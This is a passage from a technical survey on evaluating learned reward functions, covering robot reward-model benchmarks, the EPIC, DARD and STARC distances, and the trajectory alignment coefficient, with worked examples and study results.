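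For this reason, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, used both measures. To find out whether the complicated training losses in recent papers were better than simple ones, they fine-tuned the same vision-language model on the same demonstrations with six losses. They then tested each version on three simulated tasks absent from the training data. For each task, they used 10,000 pairs of moments from random and mediocre episodes, and 50 expert episodes for value-order correlation.

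A simple triplet loss did best on average. It resembles the hinge loss of Edwards and colleagues, but it compares two moments under the same instruction and trains the reward function to score the later one higher. The table shows its results with scores averaged over three cameras.

| Task | Pairs in the right order | Value-order correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 76.4% | 0.95 |
| Open a drawer | 67.0% | 0.90 |
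| Open a door | 65.0% | 0.07 |
| **Average** | 69.5% | 0.64 |

The door and drawer rewards have almost the same pairwise accuracy, but predicted progress hardly rises when an expert opens the door. All six losses had this problem on the door. The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. With a more complicated loss called LIV, the drawer reward had a value-order correlation of 0.80 but put only 47.9% of pairs in the right order, slightly worse than guessing. Roy and colleagues argue that a reward should do well on both tests. Their results show that each test catches errors the other misses, but they did not train any policies, so they did not show whether passing both is enough to train a good one.

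### Whether lower error trains better policies

Lee and colleagues tested this for MAE on their three simulated tasks. They saved the five-level reward model at several stages of its training, measured each checkpoint's error on unseen simulated episodes, and trained policies on its scores until the policies stopped improving. They also included the original model without fine-tuning. The correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.83.

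This is good evidence that large differences in error matter, but weaker evidence for the benchmark's ranking. The checkpoints came from one reward model and differed mainly in how much they had learned, so the early ones were probably worse in every respect. People usually consult a benchmark to choose between finished models that make different kinds of mistakes. Three tasks in one simulator also cannot show that the correlation holds for the hundreds of real tasks in the benchmark, and the small number of policies makes the confidence interval wide.

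As a separate check, the table combines three studies that each used two reward models to train policies on physical robots. The number after each model is its MAE on RoboRewardBench, as reported by Lee and colleagues for the first two tasks and by Memmel and colleagues for the others.

| Task | Before training | Reward with lower error | Reward with higher error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 50% (RoboReward 8B, 0.67) | 10% (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, 0.91) |
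| Pull out a drawer | 10% | 80% (RoboReward 8B, 0.67) | 45% (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, 0.91) |
| One-stage task | 20% | 85% (Robometer, 0.75) | 55% (RoboReward 4B, 0.85) |
| Two-stage task | 20% | 70% (Robometer, 0.75) | 20% (RoboReward 4B, 0.85) |
| Put fruit in a bowl | 10% | 100% (D&A, 0.70) | 5% (TOPReward, 1.80) |

In all five comparisons, the reward model with lower error trained the better policy. If the benchmark had no predictive value and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in 32 times. They were not fully independent, because two pairs of reward models appear twice. The researchers also chose the tasks and had developed the winning model in every comparison. The evidence supports using the benchmark to reject a poor reward model, but gives little basis for interpreting a difference as small as the 0.03 between the top two models in January.

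For the monkey and drawer tasks, Lee and colleagues also trained policies on a person's judgement of success, which raised the success rates to 75% and 90%. The human reward did better than RoboReward 8B on both tasks, but with only 20 trials per policy, the gaps could be due to chance. The human reward was either 1 or 0, so a binary success reward works well on a real robot too, provided it is correct.

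The failures in these runs were mostly false successes. In the fruit task, the untrained policy kept picking up an ice cream cone instead of a banana. TOPReward gave high scores for picking up either object, so the rewards provided no signal to correct the mistake. *Robometer* reports that RoboReward 4B frequently gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. In that experiment, the reward model's output also determined when an episode ended, so a false success both rewarded the attempt and ended it early. RoboReward 4B made these errors even though it had been trained on thousands of videos with deliberately mismatched instructions.

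### What an average over tasks hides

A policy trained for one instruction depends only on the reward for that instruction, and a benchmark average may be a poor guide to that reward's accuracy. RoboReward 8B has the lowest average error in the January ranking, but its MAE is 1.394 on a group of 71 episodes in which two arms handle a towel, which is higher than the overall error of 20 of the 22 models. GPT-5's error ranges from 0.283 to 1.366 between groups, and Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest error of any model on one group but an error of 1.491 on another. Each group contains many instructions, so the differences between individual instructions are probably larger.

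An invented example shows how completely an average can hide a reward model's failure on a few goals. Two reward models are tested on 100 goals, with the same number of episodes for each goal. Reward A is moderately inaccurate on every goal. Reward B is more accurate on 95 goals, but on the other five it gives a 5 to every complete failure and a 1 to every perfect success. The table shows their MAE.

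| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| 95 goals | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 5 goals | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| **Average over 100 goals** | 0.50 | 0.485 |

Reward B has the lower average error, but on five goals it would train a policy to fail. An evaluator would see this problem by reporting the error for each goal, or just for the ten worst.

This requires several episodes per goal, including both successes and failures. Two of each are enough to reveal a reward that swaps success and failure. Four labelled episodes for each of 100 goals is 400 labels, fewer than RoboArena alone contributes to the benchmark. Smaller errors are harder to detect. With so few episodes, some of the worst-looking goals will look bad by chance, so the evaluator should collect new episodes for those goals before concluding that the reward is wrong.

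## Distances between reward functions

An evaluator who knows the true reward can compare the learned reward with it move by move, without human labels. Simply subtracting one from the other is a poor way to compare them. In the small maze with a hall, a blue room and a yellow room, the shaped reward had the largest average error but still trained the right behaviour. Researchers have therefore designed distances that first remove differences that do not affect which behaviour is best. The three main ones, EPIC, DARD and STARC, differ mostly in what they assume about the environment.

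### EPIC step by step

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore potential shaping and positive scaling. It converts both rewards to a standard form without their shaping (canonicalisation), then measures how well the results correlate.

The evaluator first chooses a distribution of states and a distribution of actions. Let M(x) be the average reward for moving from state x to a random next state with a random action, and let μ be the average of M(x) over all states. The canonical form of a reward R, for action a taking the agent from state s to state s′, is

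C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γμ

Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. If φ is the average potential, the four terms change by these amounts:

| Term | Change |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γM(s′) | γ²φ − γΦ(s′) |
| −M(s) | −γφ + Φ(s) |
| −γμ | −γ²φ + γφ |

The changes add up to 0, so the shaped and unshaped rewards have the same canonical form.

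In the maze, γ is 0.9 and the potentials are 5 for the hall, 10 for the yellow room and 0 for the blue room. Suppose the true reward is 1 for every move that ends in the blue room, including moves the walls block, and that all three states are equally likely. Under the shaped reward, M is then −0.17 for the hall, −5.17 for the yellow room and 4.83 for the blue room, and μ is −0.17. The canonical reward for entering the blue room from the hall is −4 + 0.9 × 4.83 + 0.17 + 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.67.

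| | True reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to blue room | 1 | −4 | 0.67 |
| Hall to yellow room | 0 | 4 | −0.33 |
| Yellow room to hall | 0 | −5.5 | −0.33 |

The second step removes differences in scale. The evaluator draws moves from a coverage distribution, which is Gleave and colleagues' name for the evaluation distribution, and computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards on those moves. The EPIC distance is

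D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Multiplying a reward by ten leaves ρ unchanged, so the maze reward that was ten times too large has a distance of 0 from the true reward.

The reward that was 0.2 too high also has a distance of 0, although it trains the agent to walk back and forth forever. EPIC assumes a task that never ends, where adding a constant is harmless. For a maze that ends at the blue room, the evaluator has to treat the end as a state that the agent never leaves, with a reward of 0 under both functions, and include the move of staying there in the coverage distribution. With equal weight on that move and the three ordinary ones, the distance rises to 0.14, which is still small for a reward that produces the worst possible behaviour.

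### What a distance implies about regret

Path and Cliff, the two rewards in the three-by-three grid described earlier, have the same optimal policy unless the agent can slip. Their EPIC distance is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.85, so EPIC detects the difference even if the agent never slips. But the distance does not show when the difference matters, so an engineer whose robot never slips could reject a good reward because of it.

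Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on the damage that a given distance can do. If R is the true reward, the regret of the best policy for the learned reward is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward, and K depends on how well the coverage distribution represents the moves the two optimal policies make. For every move, K times its probability under the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that move at any given time step. If the policy trained on the learned reward is certain to make a move at some step, and only one in a thousand moves in the coverage data is that move, K is at least 1,000. If the data never contain the move, no K is large enough and the bound does not apply.

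The bound holds for any environment with the same states and actions, as long as K is large enough for the policies there, but it is very loose. The maze has three states, two actions and three possible next states, so a uniform coverage distribution over all 18 combinations gives K = 18. The bound then rules out the maximum regret of 1 only if the distance is below 0.001. The theorem guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it gives no useful limit on regret at a distance of 0.05.

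Leaving out impossible transitions makes K smaller and the bound tighter, but leaving out too many is worse than leaving out too few, because the evaluator usually doesn't know in advance which states a policy trained on the learned reward will visit.

### Predicting returns in PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts the outcome of training in PointMaze, the simulated task where a point must move around a wall. They collected moves from a policy that acts at random, from an expert, and from a mixture that switches between the two with 5% probability at each step. The table compares the resulting distances with the true returns of policies trained on each reward. Values closer to zero are better. They designed the fifth reward, Mirage, to make the distance misleading.

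| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | Return | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, sees states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, sees states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
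| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The four learned rewards rank in the same order under all three sets of moves, and this order matches that of the returns in the original maze. The AIRL rewards have large distances even though the policies trained alongside them did well, so EPIC detected a failure that was not visible from those policies' performance.

The distances also predicted which rewards would fail after the wall moved, although all the data came from the original maze. A policy trained in the original maze runs straight into the new wall, so it would not have helped predict these failures. The distances did not predict the order of the two good rewards. The reward fitted to preferences did better than even the true reward in the changed maze, which no measure of closeness to the true reward could have predicted.

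Four learned rewards in one task are enough to show that EPIC can separate good rewards from terrible ones. The evidence for smaller differences comes from a second test, in which the researchers saved the reward functions at several stages of learning and trained policies on them. Distance and regret fell together as learning progressed. But these rewards differed mainly in how much they had learned, like the checkpoints of a single robot reward model.

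### Mirage and the choice of moves

Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Policies trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worse AIRL reward. Random actions rarely reach the spot and the expert never needs to go there, so with data from either one, Mirage measured closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards. Mixing expert and random actions reached the spot more often, because the expert actions carried the point around the wall and the random ones then took it away from the goal. With the mixed data, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.397.

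This is consistent with the regret bound. A policy trained on Mirage heads for the spot, but the spot is rare in the random data, so K is very large and the bound allows a large regret even at a distance of 0.017. With random moves, the wide 95% interval for Mirage was a further warning. It ran from about 0.003 to 0.035, while the intervals for the four learned rewards were within 1% of their means. A few rare moves evidently accounted for most of the measured distance. An evaluator who sees such an interval should collect more data around those moves. With expert moves there was no such warning, because even the top of the interval was below 0.0001.

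A narrow set of moves can also make a good reward look bad. When the researchers confined a random policy to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the reward fitted to true values, which trains nearly expert policies, had a larger distance (0.705) than the worst AIRL reward (0.558). They sensibly recommend covering a broad range of plausible moves, but the mixture worked in PointMaze partly because the expert happened to pass near the false goal. The mixture would also have missed an error in a part of the maze that neither policy visited.

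### How long it takes

The researchers timed 25 comparisons between five rewards in PointMass, a simpler task in which the agent moves along a line. A quick version of EPIC with 4,096 sampled moves took 17 seconds, and its widest 95% interval was 0.023. The full version took just under two hours. An alternative measure, which searches for the shaping and scaling that bring one reward closest to the other, took 31 hours according to the paper's main text, but about 8 in its table of running times. It was also less accurate, giving a distance of 0.58 between two rewards that differ only by shaping, while EPIC gave less than 0.001.

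Training three policies on each of the five rewards would have taken about four hours, so the full version of EPIC was only about twice as fast. But this task is simple, and a policy for it trains in 16 minutes. EPIC saves much more time on tasks where one training run takes days, because its running time depends on how quickly the reward functions can be computed, not on how hard the task is to learn.

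### Rewards for impossible moves

EPIC's average M(x) includes moves from x to every other state, even when the move is impossible. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward may be badly wrong on impossible moves. For example, a home robot never teleports across a room, so its training data contain no such move, and the reward function could output anything for it.

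For example, suppose a learned reward for the small maze is correct for every possible move but gives 10 instead of 1 for jumping directly from the yellow room to the blue one, which the walls prevent. The yellow room's average rises from 0.33 to 3.33, which changes the canonical reward of every real move. The EPIC distance, measured only on the three real moves, is 0.62. This is worse than the first AIRL reward's distance on random moves, even though the learned reward trains perfect behaviour.

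In a maze with thousands of states, one error like this would hardly matter. Gleave and colleagues prove that an error on a single move shifts the canonical form in proportion to the probability of drawing that action and next state. But in a large environment, moving directly between most pairs of states is impossible, and these impossible moves can together dominate the averages.

Wulfe and colleagues propose a distance called DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses a model of the environment to choose the next states. Let S′ be a state that a random action can lead to from s, and S″ a state that a random action can lead to from s′. DARD replaces EPIC's canonical form with

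R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where A is a random action. Shaping still cancels, for the same reason as before. The first two terms in the brackets use only possible moves. The last can use a slightly impossible one, because S″ is a state reachable from s′ rather than from S′, but the two are usually close together. The final step is the same correlation as in EPIC.

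The researchers compared the distances in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm must reach a target. They trained policies on each reward and repeated the whole procedure, including data collection, five times. The table gives average distances from the true reward on random moves. Policies trained on the true reward scored 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher (higher is better).

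| Task | Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Noise on impossible moves only | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Fitted to reward values | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Fitted to preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Noise on impossible moves only | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | Fitted to reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Fitted to preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

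In Bouncing Balls, EPIC gave large distances to three rewards that all trained good policies. To test whether the impossible moves EPIC uses caused these distances, Wulfe and colleagues trained another reward on the same kind of moves. Its EPIC distance was only 0.014, and its policies were about as good as the others, which is convincing evidence that the impossible moves were the cause. The problem may be less severe elsewhere, because the researchers deliberately gave the Bouncing Balls rewards input features that are sensitive to such moves.

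In Reacher, EPIC placed the reward fitted to preferences closer to the true reward than the other learned reward, but policies trained on the preference reward scored less than half as much as those trained on the other. DARD ranked the two correctly, both here and with expert moves. However, its distances were 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the other, a small gap for such a large difference in return. The 0.064 alone would have given little reason to expect a failure.

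DARD does not need an exact model of the environment. When the researchers replaced the exact model with neural networks trained to predict the next state, DARD ranked the reward functions in the same order. However, DARD assumes that the environment will behave the same way after deployment, so unlike EPIC, it can't be used to anticipate the effects of changes in the environment.

DARD also works poorly when neighbouring moves have almost identical rewards, as they do in PointMaze, where each step is tiny. Once DARD has subtracted the rewards of neighbouring moves, little remains except the learned reward's noise. For a reward fitted to true values in PointMaze, Wulfe and colleagues measured a DARD distance of 0.195 and an EPIC distance of 0.015. When they made each time step five times longer, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. An evaluator should therefore check how much the true reward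 varies between the actions available in a state before relying on DARD.

### STARC

Two reward functions can divide reward differently among an action's possible outcomes while giving the action the same average reward. EPIC and DARD do not remove this harmless difference. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances from Skalse and colleagues, removes it too. STARC canonicalises the reward functions, normalises them, and then measures the distance between them.

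For the first step, the evaluator chooses any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s when the agent follows that policy. One suitable canonical form, called VAL, is

average over next states S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

This is how much better the action is than the fixed policy's average result. Shaping cancels because it lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), and averaging over S′ removes any shift of reward between outcomes. The formula uses rewards only for possible transitions, so it also avoids the objection to EPIC.

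The table applies it to the maze, with a policy that chooses either room with equal probability when it is in the hall.

| | True reward | Shaped | 0.2 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to blue room | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.13 |
| Hall to yellow room | −0.16 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| Yellow room to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second step divides each column by its size, and the third measures how far apart the results are. The shaped reward has a distance of 0 from the true one. The reward that was 0.2 too high points in exactly the opposite direction, so it gets the largest possible distance. That distance is correct because this reward ranks every policy in the maze in reverse order.

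The evaluator can choose different formulas for each step. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use the smallest of all reward functions with the same shaping-free content, and halve the final distance so that it runs from 0 to 1. They study methods that infer a reward from a person's behaviour, which requires an assumption about how people choose actions. They show that a very slight error in this assumption can lead to a large distance between the inferred and true rewards. STARC suits this kind of theoretical work because it doesn't require a training run.

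### Upper and lower bounds on regret

Skalse and colleagues call a distance sound if a small value guarantees low regret. Let J₁(π) be the true expected return of a policy π. Suppose that the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as policy π₁. The distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all such pairs of policies and all pairs of rewards,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d

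The term in brackets, max J₁ − min J₁, is the gap between the true returns of the best and worst policies. A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that some pair of policies loses at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d. Soundness gives an upper bound on worst-case regret and completeness gives a lower bound, so the distance is small exactly when the worst-case regret is small.

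Every STARC distance has both properties. Any other distance that has them can differ from STARC only by constant factors, so little improvement is possible by this standard. But the constants depend on the environment, and a large U would make the upper bound as uninformative as EPIC's was in the maze.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC has neither property. To show that it isn't sound, they take a reward and its exact opposite, make both tiny, and add a large component to each that doesn't affect any policy's average return. EPIC doesn't remove this component, so the two rewards look almost identical. For example, imagine a game that the agent plays forever, in which each action leads to heads or tails with equal probability.

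| | Action A, heads | Action A, tails | Action B, heads | Action B, tails | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 101 | −99 | 99 | −101 | 1 | −1 |
| Learned reward | 99 | −101 | 101 | −99 | −1 | 1 |

The correlation is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is 0.01, but an agent trained on the learned reward always takes the worse action. With γ = 0.9, its return is 20 below optimal, which is the entire gap between the best and worst policies.

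This doesn't contradict the regret bound of Gleave and colleagues. Their bound is proportional to the size of the individual rewards, which is about 100 here, so it allows a loss of at least 320. Skalse and colleagues instead compare the loss with the gap between the best and worst returns. This is more useful for deciding whether to train on a reward, because it shows how much of that gap the agent could lose. Their definition also covers any two policies, while the original EPIC bound covers only optimal ones.

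The proof that EPIC is not complete uses two reward functions that give a positive reward for only one action in one state. The first gives more if the action leads to one outcome, and the second gives more if it leads to another. In any environment, the action's average reward is positive under both functions, so both rank policies by how often they take that action. Choosing a policy by one function therefore can't cause regret under the other, yet the EPIC distance between them is above 0.

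DARD is not complete either, because its last term can include impossible moves. For example, in a loop of three states where every action leads to the next state, all policies are equivalent, but two rewards that differ only on impossible moves can have a positive DARD distance.

### How the three distances compare in practice

Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and four actions, along with several random rewards for each. For 49,152 pairs of rewards, they calculated the regret and 223 distances, each made from a different combination of choices for the three steps. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance using VAL and the same type of normalisation. Changing the normalisation and final measure raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

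These choices can matter more than the canonical form. One combination that used EPIC's canonical form had a correlation of only 0.052. VAL was less sensitive to these choices, and it did better than EPIC's form in 40 of the 42 combinations tested with both.

The comparison favours distances that use information about the environment, since EPIC uses none. It also doesn't test the main problem that Wulfe and colleagues identified, which is that learned rewards are less reliable on impossible moves than on possible ones. Random reward functions have no training data, so they don't have this problem. Nobody has yet compared all three distances on a large set of learned rewards, the case that matters most to an evaluator.

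In a second experiment, Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance in Reacher, where it can't be calculated exactly because there are infinitely many states. On a scale from 0 to 2, the distances from the true reward were as follows.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Same reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| Additional, less valuable target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
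| Exact opposite | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the first distance should be 0 and the last should be 2. The researchers suggest that sampling errors add up instead of cancelling, because the calculation sums absolute values. An evaluator could use estimates like these to rank candidate rewards, but not to decide whether any of them is good enough. It helps to include a shaped copy of the true reward in every comparison, since its estimated distance shows how much of the other values could be error.

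### Using a distance for many goals

With a goal-conditioned reward, the evaluator computes the distance separately for each goal. Unlike goal retrieval accuracy, the distance compares states under the same goal. A bonus for standing in a hallway therefore increases the distance if the coverage distribution includes the hallway.

The computation is practical for small reward functions. If each goal took the full 17 seconds of the quick EPIC test, 2,401 goals would take about 11 hours for each candidate reward. Training three policies per goal, at 16 minutes each, would take 82 days. STARC with VAL would take longer than EPIC, because in a large environment the evaluator has to train a network to estimate V for every reward and goal. Training that network is still easier than training a policy, since the policy that V describes never changes.

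EPIC is harder to use with large reward models. The quick EPIC test computes nearly 17 million rewards. At the 3.5 cents per episode that Memmel and colleagues paid to score robot videos, this would cost almost $600,000 for a single goal. Many of these models also score whole videos, whereas EPIC needs a reward for each move.

The greatest obstacle is that every goal needs its own true reward. In a maze, one formula can supply them all, but most real tasks have no such formula. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a proxy from a large amount of human data and using it in place of the true reward. Because EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality,

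D(learned, true) ≤ D(learned, proxy) + D(proxy, true)

one good proxy can serve any number of candidates. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a candidate is 0.10 from the proxy, the candidate is at most 0.15 from the true reward.

Ranking candidates requires a more accurate proxy than approving them does. In this example, the first candidate's true distance lies between 0.05 and 0.15. A second candidate at 0.14 from the proxy has a true distance between 0.09 and 0.19, so either could be closer to the true reward. Their distances from the proxy would have to differ by more than 0.10 to guarantee which is closer.

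A single goal-conditioned proxy could cover every goal, but its error has to be small for each one. Otherwise, a candidate that makes the same mistakes as the proxy would look excellent on the goals where both are wrong. The evaluator can look for such mistakes by checking the proxy against new human judgements on a random sample of goals, though this will often miss rare errors.

EPIC can measure how far the candidates are from each other even without a trusted proxy. Gleave and colleagues propose using these distances to group reward models from different methods or datasets. They reason that a large group is more likely to be correct because several methods produced similar rewards. This works only if the methods make different mistakes. For instance, models trained on the same flat images of a robot hand could all give a hand in front of an object the reward for holding it.

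## Agreement with rankings of trajectories and policies

EPIC, DARD and STARC all require the true reward. People who can't write a formula for it can often still rank several recordings of a robot from best to worst. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how closely a learned reward agrees with that ranking. A newer measure, PPAC, uses examples of good and bad behaviour to build a ranked series of policies, then checks whether the reward puts them in the same order.

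### The trajectory alignment coefficient

A trajectory is the record of states and actions in one run. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to rank a set of trajectories, or to compare some of the pairs. The learned reward ranks the same pairs by their discounted returns. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

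σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Without ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q)/(P + Q).

The paper's example is a self-driving car. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

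| Rank | Person | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe drive | Safe drive (10) |
| 2 | Stay parked | Gamble (4) |
| 3 | Gamble | Stay parked (0) |
| 4 | Crash | Crash (−50) |

The four items make six pairs, and the person and the reward disagree on only one, whether the gamble is better than staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. They would agree on all six if a crash had a return below −90. The disagreement is serious because an agent trained on this reward would accept a 10% chance of crashing whenever a perfectly safe drive was impossible.

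Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the coefficient. Potential shaping does not change it either, provided the two trajectories in each pair start in the same state or are drawn from the same distribution of starting states. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary. In the small maze, shaping lowers the return of every route from the hall by 5 and of every route from the yellow room by 10. The route from the yellow room to the blue room has a true return of 0.9, and the route that starts in the hall and visits the yellow room first has a true return of 0.81. Shaping changes these returns to −9.1 and −4.19, which reverses their order.

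The proofs also assume that the task never ends. In the maze, which does end, the reward that was 0.2 too high ranks the three routes in reverse order. Its coefficient is correctly −1, whereas EPIC gave the same reward a distance of at most 0.14.

### How many trajectories to rank

People can rank only a few trajectories by hand. To find out how many are enough, the researchers used Hungry-Thirsty, the grid task in which the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They calculated the coefficients of 54 reward functions on 1,200 trajectories, using the task's true score in place of a human ranking. They then repeated this with smaller sets of trajectories and checked whether the coefficients still put the 54 functions in the same order.

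| Trajectories ranked | Kendall's tau with the order from 1,200 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

With 12 trajectories, about one in twelve pairs of reward functions changes order. This is good enough for discarding bad reward functions, but someone choosing between similar ones should rank at least 25 trajectories. To cover different kinds of behaviour, the researchers took equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-scoring trajectories from partially trained agents.

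Scores can be hard to compare when they are computed on different trajectories. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) reports the coefficients of five reward-learning methods on simulated robots, using trajectories from training. The paper's own method, R4, had the highest coefficient on two of the three tasks (0.72 and 0.63) but came fourth on the other, with 0.60 against 0.88 for the best. If each reward was scored on trajectories from its own training run, some of these gaps may come from the trajectories, because pairs are harder to order when a run produces many similar trajectories.

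### Two studies with practitioners

In the 2025 study, 11 people with reinforcement learning experience chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. They also saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, which they were told came from an expert. With only the reward functions and the ranking, they picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw each function's coefficient, and to 95% when a plot showed where the rankings differed. With the coefficient but no plot, their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale.

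The choices were mostly easy for anyone who could see the coefficient. In 11 of the 12 pairs, one reward function trained agents that averaged about 30 to 50 steps without hunger, and the other trained agents that managed fewer than two. The "expert" ranking also came from the task's true score, so it contained no human mistakes. The study shows that the coefficient helps people reject useless rewards, but gives little evidence on whether it helps them choose between two reasonable ones.

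In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting eight weights in the reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. The preferences came from one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change to the weights. The other five saw only the returns of the two trajectories in each pair, which they could use to check the reward function against individual preferences.

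The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward, with five seeds. Agents trained on rewards from the group that saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group. The workload rating was 2.8 with the coefficient and 4.1 without it. The difference in landings was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but its size is very uncertain because there were so few participants.

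The individual results, sorted here by coefficient, also show how well it predicts training.

| Coefficient of final reward | Landed on the pad | Saw the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 99% | Yes |
| 0.76 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 60% | Yes |
| 0.73 | 17% | Yes |
| 0.68 | 0% | No |
| 0.64 | 99% | No |
| 0.62 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.61 | 0% | No |
| 0.42 | 0% | Yes |
| 0.41 | 0% | No |
| 0.24 | 0% | No |

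Agents trained on the three rewards with coefficients below 0.5 failed completely, and those trained on the top three did fairly well or very well. For coefficients between 0.61 and 0.73, success ranged from 0% to 100%. An engineer could have used the coefficient to discard the bottom three rewards, but would have had to train agents on the middle five to choose among them.

The participants who saw the coefficient changed their weights 44 times on average, checking against the same 148 pairs each time. This can inflate the final coefficient, as fitting a model to its test data would. The same paper also trains reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. In Lunar Lander, agents trained on these models landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the standard preference-learning loss, but this difference could be due to chance. Anyone who tunes or trains a reward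 this way should hold back some pairs for the final test.

### Filtering rewards in Gran Turismo

Ma and colleagues used the coefficient to decide which reward functions to train on in the racing game Gran Turismo, where even a shortened training run takes about two days. Given a short instruction to win races while obeying the rules and being a good sport, their system searched for a reward function. In each iteration, the language model GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions as code, and the system kept the five with the highest coefficients and trained an agent on each. GPT-4.1, which can interpret images, then compared all ten pairs of agents using video and driving data.

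A person watched the best agent and described its behaviour. The researchers added this description to the next iteration's prompt and the ten comparisons to the filter's dataset. Because the recorded clips varied in length, the filter compared their average reward per step instead of their returns. The researchers ran ten searches of four iterations each.

The final agents were compared with GT Sophy, which was trained with a reward that experts designed by hand. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time than GT Sophy in collisions or off the course.

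| Search method | Valid agents | Placed better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards written and five trained per iteration | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward written and trained per iteration | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten written and five trained, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The full system did best, but the filter probably contributed little. To test the filter, the researchers pooled all 400 comparisons from the ten searches and calculated coefficients on random subsets of different sizes. For each pair of agents, they checked whether the reward with the higher coefficient had trained the agent that GPT-4.1 preferred. The coefficient was comfortably better than guessing only when it was calculated from about 100 comparisons. During the searches, the filter had no comparisons in the first iteration and 10, 20 and 30 in the next three. The advantage over writing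 one reward at a time therefore probably came mostly from training five agents and keeping the best.

Sampling error explains much of the problem. If a reward agrees with 70% of all preferences, its true coefficient is 0.4. With N independent comparisons, the standard error is 2 × √(0.7 × 0.3/N), which is 0.29 for 10 comparisons and 0.09 for 100. With 10 comparisons, a reward that agrees with 70% of preferences will often score above one that agrees with 80%. The actual comparisons were also less informative than independent ones, because each set of 10 involved only five agents.

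The labels also contained errors. GPT-4.1 agreed with human judges on 74% of pairs, while the judges agreed with each other on 79%. More accurate labels might reduce the number of comparisons needed.

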